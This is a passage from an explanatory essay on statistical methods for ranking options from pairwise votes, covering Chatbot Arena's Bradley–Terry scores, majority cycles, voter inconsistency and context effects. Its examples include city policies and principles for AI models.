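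Chiang and colleagues corrected for it by dividing each vote by the probability that its pair would appear. In the example, a vote on A against B would count for an eighth as much as a vote on another pair, and the scores would return to 0.99, 1.52 and 0. But the ranking would then depend heavily on the 20 per cent of votes that came from the other two pairs, so chance would affect it more.

The site has changed its rules since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, states that released models usually have an equal chance of appearing, although the site makes adjustments, such as giving new and leading models more comparisons. At least one model in each comparison must be publicly available, and in at least a fifth of comparisons both must be. When LMArena published its ranking software, it described the reweighting as a way to treat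 models with fewer comparisons fairly.

Reweighting can recover the scores that even sampling would have given, but only for pairs that have some chance of appearing. The claim in Arena's policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased" is therefore too strong. The 427 models in the text ranking form 90,951 pairs, and a model that the site retired in 2023 could not have been compared with one released in 2026. Reweighting cannot supply the missing votes, so the Bradley–Terry model has to infer the result from a chain of contests with other opponents. If it is wrong about those contests, the inferred result may be wrong too. Sampling pairs evenly is also a choice, because it gives a contest between two obsolete models as much weight as one between the two leaders.

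Some evidence suggests that uneven sampling matters in practice. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers computed rankings from part of the Chatbot Arena votes and part of another dataset, then compared the rankings with win rates in votes they had set aside. Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. The Glicko rating system gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Some of the inaccuracy in the Bradley–Terry rankings may have arisen because some models had too few votes, which would cause errors even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions held.

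When users want different things, Bradley–Terry scores still rank models by average win rate if sampling is even or weights successfully imitate even sampling. In that case, Haghtalab and colleagues go too far in arguing that the scores need not represent what people want in any meaningful way. But the scores don't measure a quality that all users recognise in a model, and the gap between two models' scores doesn't reliably predict a direct vote between them. Without even sampling or suitable weights, the order also depends on how the site happened to choose its pairs, and it may not match any voting rule an organiser would have chosen on purpose.

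### Counting majorities and drawing lots

Other rules use the same votes but start from the majority result in each pair. The table shows two of them applied to the 100 voters.

| Option | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score | Majority contests won | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse harmful requests | 55 | 0.99 | 2 | 100% |
| B: tell the truth | 72.5 | 1.52 | 1 | 0% |
| C: explain things simply | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

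The Copeland rule ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. A beats both of its opponents, so it comes first. A majority winner always comes first because, by definition, it wins every contest. The size of the majority has no effect, so A's narrow win over B counts as much as B's unanimous win over C.

Some AI developers apply this rule without naming it. Halpern and colleagues describe a common practice in which several people judge the same pair of answers and the developers keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as errors. Training a reward model on these labels gives the Copeland order instead of the Borda order. For the 100 voters, the labels would record that A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. A would never lose, so its score would grow without limit unless the developers added a penalty for extreme scores.

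A small step in preparing the data can therefore reverse the ranking. It also removes the information that 45 people preferred truth to refusing harmful requests. A developer who regards those votes as mistakes may want to discard them, but they should count if they express a different view of how AI models should behave.

Counting majorities requires far more votes than averaging. New York had fewer valid votes than pairs, so many pairs had no votes, and a single person would have decided the "majority" in many others. But each idea had enough votes across all its opponents for a reasonable estimate of its average win rate. Wiki surveys therefore have a practical reason to use averages, even if their organisers care most about majorities. Arena's text ranking has an average of about 102 votes per pair, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points on a close contest. Many of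 the leading models are closer together than that, so Copeland counts based only on direct votes would contain many errors.

Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Copeland rule then leaves the three tied. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed, give each option a probability of being chosen instead of a place in a ranking. The probabilities depend on each pair's margin, which is the votes for one option minus the votes for the other. A lottery is maximal if an option drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against an option drawn from any other lottery.

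If there is a majority winner, the lottery always chooses it, as it does A in the table. In a cycle, it spreads the probability across the options. Suppose that A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 30, and C beats A by 20. The maximal lottery chooses A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Against B, it has a half chance of drawing A and winning by 10 votes, and a one-sixth chance of drawing C and losing by 30, so its gains and losses balance on average. They also balance against A and C, so no option or mixture of options can beat the lottery on average.

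In this example, A has the highest probability even though its win over B is the smallest of the three. This is because B beats C by a large margin, and C is the only option that beats A.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for training AI models, which already produce different answers to the same request with different probabilities. When the public's preferences form a cycle, a model could give each of the competing answers some of the time. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, aims at this result. It trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, without first reducing the votes to one score per answer.

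The rule is harder to use for a city plan, because a mayor could hardly justify congestion pricing by saying it was drawn in a lottery that gave it a one-in-three chance. A maximal lottery also doesn't rank the options to which it gives zero probability, so it doesn't rank B against C in the table. Unlike the average win rate, it isn't affected by exact copies of an option, but Halpern and colleagues note that nearly identical copies can still affect it.

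Maximal lotteries and Copeland counts can also change abruptly when a contest is close. If six of the 55 voters came to prefer truth to refusing harmful requests and changed nothing else, B would beat A by 51 to 49. The lottery would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B, but the average win rates would move by three points each. If the 100 voters were a random sample from a city, the original 55 to 45 result would be one standard error from a tie, so a second sample could easily produce a different majority winner.

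## Checking for inconsistent answers and majority cycles

The examples so far have given every voter a settled ranking, but real voters may not have one. People use the word "inconsistent" for three separate problems. A voter may answer the same pair differently on two days, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majorities may also form the same cycle when no single voter does. An organiser can rarely distinguish these problems using vote totals alone, so each needs its own check.

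### Asking the same person twice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers randomly swapped the patients' sides and reordered the facts about them to make the pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 82 people and analysed data from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

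Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three pairs that divided participants. If someone picks the same patient 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

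Carelessness probably wasn't the main reason for the inconsistent answers. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. On the divisive pairs, participants took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. They answered inconsistently most often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

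*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar rates. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to repeated pairs differed from a person's usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. The rate was higher for pairs with more considerations on each side. These 404 were a third of the people who passed the attention checks, so they may have been more patient than most.

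Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed slightly less when they came from sessions further apart. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. Someone who starts to ignore most of the facts may be tired or may have worked out what matters to them, and the votes look the same in both cases.

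Interviews provide some evidence that people change their views as they reflect on them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes two participants who, when an interviewer asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. An organiser who averages a person's early and late answers treats such reflection as noise.

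There is less evidence about votes on AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because only ten people took part, but they give no reason to think votes on AI answers are steadier than votes on kidney patients.

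If all voters are equally inconsistent, the majority shrinks but still favours the same option. Suppose 70 per cent of voters prefer A to B, and every voter clicks the other option 14 per cent of the time. A then gets about 64 per cent of the votes. The result can reverse if one side is more inconsistent than the other. If 55 of 100 voters prefer A but click B a fifth of the time, while the other 45 always click B, A gets 44 votes. Collecting more votes would confirm the wrong majority, so it is worth comparing how often different groups change their answers.

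### One person's choices in a circle

A person can give the same answers every time and still have no ranking of the options. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring this by counting circular triads, which are sets of three options where a voter chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

Suppose one voter judges every pair of four principles, the earlier A, B and C plus D, "admit uncertainty". The voter chooses A over B, B over C, C over A, and all three over D. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. There is no need to inspect every set of three, because in a set without a circle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 sets, so with *n* options

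circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − sum of *w*(*w* − 1)/2.

Four options form four sets of three. If a voter's choices give the options 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, one option beats the other two in 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 of those sets, and the remaining set is a circular triad. A voter with a consistent ranking would give the options 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and one option would beat the other two in all four sets.

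A voter who flips a coin for every pair will produce a cycle in one of every four sets of three options on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for the three pairs are cycles. Coin flips therefore avoid a cycle three times out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that other random ways of choosing also produce few cycles, so a low count is weak evidence that a voter has stable preferences.

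Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed how a sensible person's choices might form a cycle. He offered Harvard students five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The students saw the prizes as numbers but the odds only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. One participant chose each gamble over the next 75 to 85 per cent of the time, yet chose the last over the first 85 per cent of the time.

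In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. Tversky expected some of them to choose by intellectual ability when the applicants differed widely in it, and by emotional stability and social skills when they differed only slightly. Choices were circular in about 31 per cent of the sets of three, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from people who wavered around a consistent ranking. Voters on public policy might follow a similar rule, for example by ignoring small differences in cost but not large ones.

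However, Tversky selected participants who had already shown the pattern in a preliminary session (8 of 18 for the gambles and 15 of 36 for the applicants). He tested whether he could reliably produce circular preferences and did not measure how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that the totals of a person's choices can form a circle even if the person never holds a circular preference, because their ranking can change from one occasion to the next. In the paper's example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

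Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Whenever someone's current ranking has A above B and B above C, it also has A above C. It follows that

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The professor has to choose A over C at least a third of the time, and she does.

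Only one of the eight people in Tversky's gambling experiment clearly failed this test. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 sets of pooled answers from other studies and found four clear failures, about as many as chance alone would produce. In their own experiment, 18 students judged every pair in three sets of gambles 20 times, with no preselection. Two of the 54 tests were clear failures, both from the same student. A simulation suggested that the test was strong enough to find failures, as it would detect about 77 per cent of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce.

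The argument assumes that a person draws a ranking afresh for every choice, as Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Someone who keeps one ranking for a whole session and makes occasional slips would not fit this assumption. Even so, *Risky decision making* reports that several later attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find his pattern.

Circles do appear when researchers design the options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries based on a mathematical paradox and found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choice. Three hypothetical lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes, illustrate the paradox. The first pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, the second pays 1, 6 or 8 dollars, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7 dollars. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the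 second, the second has the same chance against the third, and the third has the same chance against the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

Few pools of policies or principles have this structure, so organisers can reasonably start by assuming that most voters have a consistent ranking at any one moment, though that ranking may change within a week.

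### A majority cycle among consistent voters

Even if every voter has a fixed ranking and always votes according to it, majority preferences can still form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose that 100 new voters rank the same three principles for an AI model: refusing harmful requests (A), telling the truth (B) and explaining things simply (C). Thirty-four rank them A, B, C; 33 rank them B, C, A; and 33 rank them C, A, B.

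A beats B by 67 votes to 33, because the first and last groups both put A above B. B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. There is no majority winner, and whichever principle the organiser puts first, about two-thirds of the voters would prefer the principle that beats it.

| Option | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse harmful requests | – | 67 | 34 | 50.5 |
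| B: tell the truth | 33 | – | 67 | 50 |
| C: explain things simply | 66 | 33 | – | 49.5 |

The average win rates are almost equal, because each option wins one contest heavily and loses the other. Bradley–Terry scores also obscure the disagreement. On Arena's scale, the best-fitting scores would put A less than five points ahead of C, and the model would predict that every contest splits within one percentage point of 50–50. An organiser who published only the scores would probably report a near tie and conclude that people hardly care which principle comes first.

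A public with no preference between the options would produce nearly the same scores, but its votes would split about 50 to 50 in every pair. Readers need the result for each pair to tell the two publics apart. With 100 votes on each pair, a 67 to 33 split is more than three standard errors from even, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A cycle also lets a moderator choose the winner by removing one option from the pool. If the moderator removes C, A wins by 67 to 33. Removing A makes B the winner, and removing B makes C the winner. Some philosophers and political scientists ask whether a public whose preferences form a cycle has a collective will at all. An organiser first needs to know whether cycles are common enough to matter.

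### How common majority cycles are

If every possible ranking were equally likely, a large group would lack a majority winner about 9 per cent of the time with three options, 25 per cent with five, and nearly half the time with ten. Real opinions have more structure, which can rule out cycles. For example, the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the options lie along a line and every voter prefers options closer to their own position.

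AI regulation might fit this description if the options are no rules, some rules and strict rules. People at both ends would put "some rules" second, so nobody would put it last. In the cycle above, each of the three principles comes last for about a third of the voters, so no arrangement of the principles along a line fits the votes. Cycles are therefore more likely when a pool mixes different kinds of concern, such as safety, honesty and ease of use, as many pools about values do.

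Evidence from arenas suggests that cycles have little effect on rankings of AI models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared the Bradley–Terry model with more flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles. They used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, and about 136,000 from 2025. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual vote, so lower scores are better.

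The average penalty for the Bradley–Terry model was about 1.05 per vote. The flexible models reduced it by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of AI models left out of the fitting data. Knowing the true majorities in the cycle of 100 voters would reduce the penalty by about 0.057 per vote, nearly 300 times as much. If large cycles were widespread in arena votes, a model that allows them should have reduced the penalty by far more than 0.0002.

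Bakshi and colleagues tested predictions and did not count cycles, so cycles may still exist among closely matched models or within particular subjects. Their result is also limited evidence about values, because AI models differ in general ability and most users will prefer a much more capable model whatever else they want. Principles such as truthfulness and simplicity can't be ranked on a common scale like general ability. The moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built had only one small cycle, but the stories used to build it may have steered people in one direction.

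### Building the checks into a survey

Most wiki surveys collect too few votes per person for any of these checks. New York's respondents averaged 22 responses each, and its final pool had 36,046 pairs. If the site draws pairs evenly, someone with 22 votes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing any pair twice. The chance of voting on all three pairs in any set of three options is below 0.1 per cent, and even after 100 votes it is only about 7 per cent. Repeat judgments are also a problem in arenas, where users normally write a new prompt each time and so don't judge the same two answers again.

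With so few votes per person, an organiser who finds three 67 to 33 majorities that form a cycle can't tell whether the voters belong to three groups with different rankings or all waver between the same three rankings, like the professor. Thurstone had the same difficulty with his students' votes in 1927.

The site can measure wavering by showing each voter one earlier pair again with the sides swapped, preferably on another day. Without the swap, someone who always clicks the left box would look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that repeated pairs of AI answers in this way after a substantial delay, and included pairs of identical answers to check that people were paying attention. If 500 voters each repeat one pair, the standard error on the share who change their answer is about two percentage points. The organiser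 should include some close pairs, because people rarely change their answers to easy ones.

To look for circular preferences, the organiser can choose some sets of three options in advance and show some voters all three pairs, with other pairs in between. Slips alone will produce some circles. Suppose a voter ranks the options A, B, C but clicks the wrong one with probability *e* each time. A slip on A against C alone creates a circle, and so do slips on both of the other pairs without one on A against C. The total probability is

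(1 − *e*)²*e* + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

The probability that the voter gives two different answers to the same pair is 2*e*(1 − *e*), exactly twice the probability that slips make a triangle circular. So if 24 per cent of repeated answers change, slips should make about 12 per cent of the triangles circular. A much higher share would suggest that some voters really do have circular preferences. This is only a rough guide, because people probably slip less often on A against C, the pair furthest apart in their ranking.

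Checking for majority cycles requires many votes on each pair, which is feasible if the organiser checks only the leading options. The top ten form 45 pairs, so 100 votes on each would take 4,500 votes, about a sixth of the 26,604 valid votes in New York's survey. The organiser should collect these votes in a separate final round and keep them out of the main scores, since concentrating votes on a few pairs can change the ranking.

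The organiser can then publish a table with the vote count and result for every pair. With 100 votes per pair, a majority of 60 or more is at least two standard errors from an even split. Smaller majorities shouldn't count as evidence of a cycle, because if the public is evenly split on three pairs, a quarter of samples will show a cycle by chance. But if three clear majorities form a cycle, the organiser should report those three results instead of announcing that A came first with a score of 50.5.

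## Checking whether a choice depends on what it is compared with

A survey can pass all these checks and still give misleading scores if voters value an option differently depending on the option beside it or on how the screen presents the pair. Researchers call this context dependence. For example, a resident might find "add ten bike lanes" ambitious beside "add two bike lanes" but timid beside "close the city centre to cars", and a single score for "add ten bike lanes" can't reflect both judgments.

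### What one score per option promises

If each option has one Bradley–Terry score, the results of two contests determine the result of a third. Suppose A beats B by odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C by odds of 3 to 1. A must then beat C by odds of 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This is the product rule. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so

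log-odds of A over C = log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a set of scores can reproduce every result exactly only if the log-odds of each option beating the next add up to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. Xing tested this on 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models from Chatbot Arena. No set of scores could account for about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), although the evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model.

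Votes can break the product rule without context dependence. In the first example of 100 voters, each voter had a fixed ranking, and the rule failed because their rankings differed.

Xing shows that the rule can also fail when voters agree. Suppose everyone would rank A, B, C after careful thought, but A's advantage over C takes effort to notice, while B's advantage over C is obvious. A might then beat both B and C by 60 to 40, and B might beat C by 88 to 12. B would have the highest average win rate, 64% to A's 60%, even though A wins both its contests. A close vote can therefore mean that two options are about equally good, or that people missed an important difference, such as whether a cited web page supports a claim.

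The product rule can also hold when presentation affects every vote. If voters consistently favour answers in a familiar format, each answer in that format gets the same bonus in every contest. The bonus becomes part of the answer's score, so the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a stronger rule that also covers choices between three or more options. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, write it as

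P(choose *s* from a menu) = *vₛ* / (sum of *v* over all options on the menu),

where *vₛ* is a positive number for how desirable option *s* is. The odds between two options depend only on their own values, so they stay the same whatever else is on the menu. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Luce's axiom therefore implies the product rule, but votes on pairs could obey the product rule perfectly even if people broke the axiom whenever they saw three options.

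Neither rule keeps average win rates the same when the pool changes, because each option's score then covers a different set of opponents.

### Debreu's two recordings

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about records. Suppose a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60 per cent of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony under another conductor, and she likes the two recordings equally. In Luce's formula the Debussy has a value of 3 and each Beethoven recording a value of 2, so she should now choose the Debussy 3/7 of the time, or 43 per cent. But a second conductor gives her little reason to want Beethoven more often, so she would probably still choose the Debussy about 60 per cent of the time and divide the rest between the two Beethoven recordings.

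Later writers used buses instead of records. In a version by Gul and colleagues, a traveller choosing between a train and any one of three differently coloured buses takes the bus 60 per cent of the time. Offered all four, the traveller takes the train 40 per cent of the time and each bus 20 per cent. Each bus beats the train in a pair, but the train is the most popular choice among all four. If the traveller also has no preference between the buses, one score per option fits the pairwise results perfectly, so a site that shows only pairs could never detect that the choice depends on which other options are offered.

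Near-copies can break the product rule as well, if one of them is slightly better. Thurstone divided the gap between two offences by their combined scatter, and his formula treated the scatter of one offence as unrelated to that of another. The scatter of two Beethoven recordings is closely related, because a listener in the mood for Beethoven will value both more highly. When she compares them, her mood cancels out and only the details that differ are left, such as the conductor's tempo. If each option has a scatter of 1 and the two scatters have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is

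Φ((*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*) / √(2(1 − *ρ*))).

Suppose the first recording averages 0.2 higher than the second, and the Debussy averages the same as the second. If the listener's taste for Debussy varies independently, the first recording beats the Debussy 56 per cent of the time and the second beats it 50 per cent of the time. A model that gives each option one score would then predict that the first recording beats the second 56 per cent of the time. If the listener's tastes for the two recordings have a correlation of 0.9, the first actually beats the second 67 per cent of the time.

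He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, build this idea into a general model, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference in value between the two options divided by how different they are. Votes on policies could easily fit this model. "Repair 1,000 street lights" and "repair 1,200 street lights" might each win about half their votes against longer library hours, but almost everyone would choose 1,200 repairs over 1,000.

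### Near-copies in arena votes

AI companies release many near-copies of their own models, so arena votes provide a large test. Bakshi and colleagues used the 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from their comparison of statistical models. Before looking at the results, they labelled each pair of AI models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

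log-odds of *i* over *j* = *k* × (*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*),

with a separate *k* for each kind of pair and *k* = 1 for unrelated models. A value above 1 means that votes are more decisive, or further from an even split, than the scores predict. After they removed ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, 1.14 million votes remained.

Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted, with a 95 per cent range of 1.20 to 1.76. The multiplier was 1.26 for votes between sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for votes between models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). These multipliers apply to log-odds, so percentages change by less. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55 per cent into 57, and a predicted 70 per cent into 76.

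Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive votes between it and the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3 per cent. The standard error on the direct result is only about half a percentage point.

Bakshi and colleagues also made this comparison for other pairs without fitting any scores. Suppose one model beats a shared opponent 70 per cent of the time and another beats the same opponent 60 per cent of the time. Their odds are 2.33 and 1.5, so the first model's implied odds of beating the second are 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56, or about 61 per cent. The researchers averaged these estimates over all shared opponents and compared them with the direct votes. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones, almost exactly as the product rule predicts. For versions, sizes and models from one lab, the direct log-odds were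 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 times the implied ones. Unrelated models that joined the arena within two weeks of each other showed no such effect, so launch timing probably wasn't the cause.

The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models. But voters who did choose between versions agreed more than the scores predict. Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls every result towards an even split and hides much of this agreement.

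| Votes and treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties removed | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties removed | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The 2025 figures come from far fewer votes, on 53 newer models. Together they differ clearly from 1 (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to be confident about each kind of pair separately. The figures are consistent with the earlier results but don't strongly confirm them.

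Similar wording may explain much of the pattern. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording went with a multiplier of 1.12, compared with about 1.07 for similarity in meaning. Knowing that two models were related added almost no information once the researchers accounted for how similarly their answers were worded. In a smaller set of votes from 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor of decisive votes, and knowing whether the models were related still added information. If the same is true of statements in a wiki survey, organisers should first check pairs that share most of their words.

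These votes can't show whether anyone's valuation of a model changed with its opponent. Voters may focus on the few differences between two similar answers, or they may disagree about something that related models share, such as a chatty tone. That disagreement would affect comparisons with unrelated models but cancel out between related ones, even if every voter's opinion of each model stayed the same. Xing's account of limited attention fits less well, because it predicts less decisive votes between answers that are hard to tell apart.

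The effect hardly changed the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, models' scores moved by an average of 2.2 points on Arena's scale, and none moved by more than 8. No two related models swapped places. About 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models, so comparisons between related models had little influence on the scores.

This dependence matters more to a company that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In a simulation based on the fitted multipliers, estimates from 1,000 votes against other opponents were typically wrong by 3.0 percentage points. Most of this error was bias, which more votes would not remove. With 1,000 direct votes between the two versions, the typical error was 1.5 points. A city choosing between two drafts of the same proposal would likewise do better to have people vote directly between them.

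To test Luce's axiom itself, Bakshi and colleagues needed menus of three answers. They used four AI models as judges and replaced an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two. As Debreu would predict, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it copied. The odds of a judge choosing the remaining answer over the copied one rose by about 10 per cent, whereas a perfect copy among three evenly matched options would double them. When the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, the increase was only about 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. Part of the 10 per cent increase may therefore have arisen because related models do well on the same prompts.

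Ratings from 1,396 people who had seen up to four AI answers on one screen showed a clear near-copy effect for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. There is therefore little evidence from people that Luce's axiom fails for AI answers.

### Experiments on what people choose

Adding a third option can also make the option it resembles more popular. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect, now called the attraction effect, in choices between products such as cars and restaurants. They added an option that was clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. More people then chose the option that was clearly better than the added one. For example, a shopper who can't decide between a cheap camera and a good one may choose the good one after seeing a worse camera at the same price as the good one.

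The attraction effect depends on how the options differ. *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023) found it when products differed in an amount people could see, such as the volume of a bottle. When the differences were qualitative, such as colour, the added option made the similar one less popular. Honesty and kindness also differ in kind rather than amount, so even the direction of the effect is hard to predict for statements of values. In 1997, the political scientist Kaisa Herne reported an attraction effect in hypothetical choices between public policies.

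Voters in a pairwise vote see only two options at a time, but they may remember earlier pairs. In experiments that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, participants first chose between products where extra quality was either cheap or expensive. This affected their choices in the next pair, which was the same for everyone. A resident who has just voted on two very expensive proposals might therefore think the next one is cheap.

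People can also reverse their preferences when they judge options separately. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but when each student saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered more. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, whereas anyone can see that a cover is torn.

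Similar reversals occur with public goods and moral judgments. In a 1993 study by Julie Irwin and colleagues, people offered more money for better consumer goods than for cleaner air when they valued each separately, but tended to prefer cleaner air when choosing between them. Neeru Paharia and colleagues (2009) described a drug company that either raised a drug's price itself or sold the drug to another firm that raised the price further. People who read about only one case judged the direct price rise more harshly, while those who compared both cases judged the sale more harshly.

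In pairwise voting, people judge options side by side. This probably helps when an option's benefits are hard to judge without a comparison, as with the dictionary entries. But it may give too much weight to a difference that people would never notice in daily life, since residents live with the policy the city adopts and rarely think about the one it rejected.

Position on the page can affect choices between values. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1987) analysed an experiment in which Americans chose the most important qualities for a child from a list of 13, including honesty and obedience. Respondents chose a quality more often when it appeared near the top of the list than when it appeared near the bottom. The effect may be smaller with two boxes side by side, because voters can easily read both.

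Phrasing can have large effects. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 54 per cent of Americans would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75 per cent would "not allow" them. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die, which means the same thing.

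Researchers have tested the effects of position and phrasing on statements of values, but they used a long list and a yes-or-no question. The attraction and joint-evaluation experiments used products, public goods, policies and descriptions of conduct, while Bakshi and colleagues studied answers from AI models. None of these experiments used pairwise votes on short statements of values, so organisers have to measure the effects in their own surveys.

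### Tests an organiser can add

The easiest precaution is to choose at random which option appears on the left. No option then benefits from its position on average, although careless clicking still pulls results towards an even split. If one voter in ten always clicks the left box, a 60 per cent majority becomes 59 per cent. When sides are random, each box should win about half the votes unless voters favour one side. In a survey as large as New York's, the standard error on that share would be 0.3 percentage points, so even a one-point preference for the left would be noticeable. The site should also randomise the order of pairs, so that the same proposal doesn't always follow an expensive one.

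To test phrasing, an organiser can write several versions of a statement, show each voter only one, and count the votes on all versions towards the same option. Adding every version to the pool would create near-copies that compete with one another. The versions must mean the same thing, so "protect the watershed" and "ban fracking in the watershed" can't be used as versions of one statement.

This test takes many votes. If New York's average of about 198 votes per idea were split between two versions, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to about 2 points would take 1,000 votes per version, so organisers should probably reserve the test for the leading ideas.

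The final round proposed earlier, with 100 votes on each of the 45 pairs among the top ten ideas, would also let the organiser compare direct and indirect results. For each pair, the organiser can work out the result implied by the two ideas' contests with the other eight, as Bakshi and colleagues did with models. In a close contest, a gap of less than about 11 points between the direct and implied results could easily be chance. Even if the product rule held, two or three of the 45 pairs would probably exceed that. A larger gap, or many moderate ones among similar statements, would show that one score per option describes those contests badly. The organiser should then publish the direct results, and would need another experiment to find the cause.

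Separate ratings can reveal reversals like Hsee's. A random group of voters rates statements one at a time, ideally with each person seeing only one or two, so that voters don't compare statements from memory. If the ratings and the pairwise votes produce different rankings, neither is automatically correct. A city dividing a fixed budget has to compare proposals, so the pairwise ranking is probably more relevant. For a rule that residents will live with for years, the separate ratings may better predict whether they will accept it.

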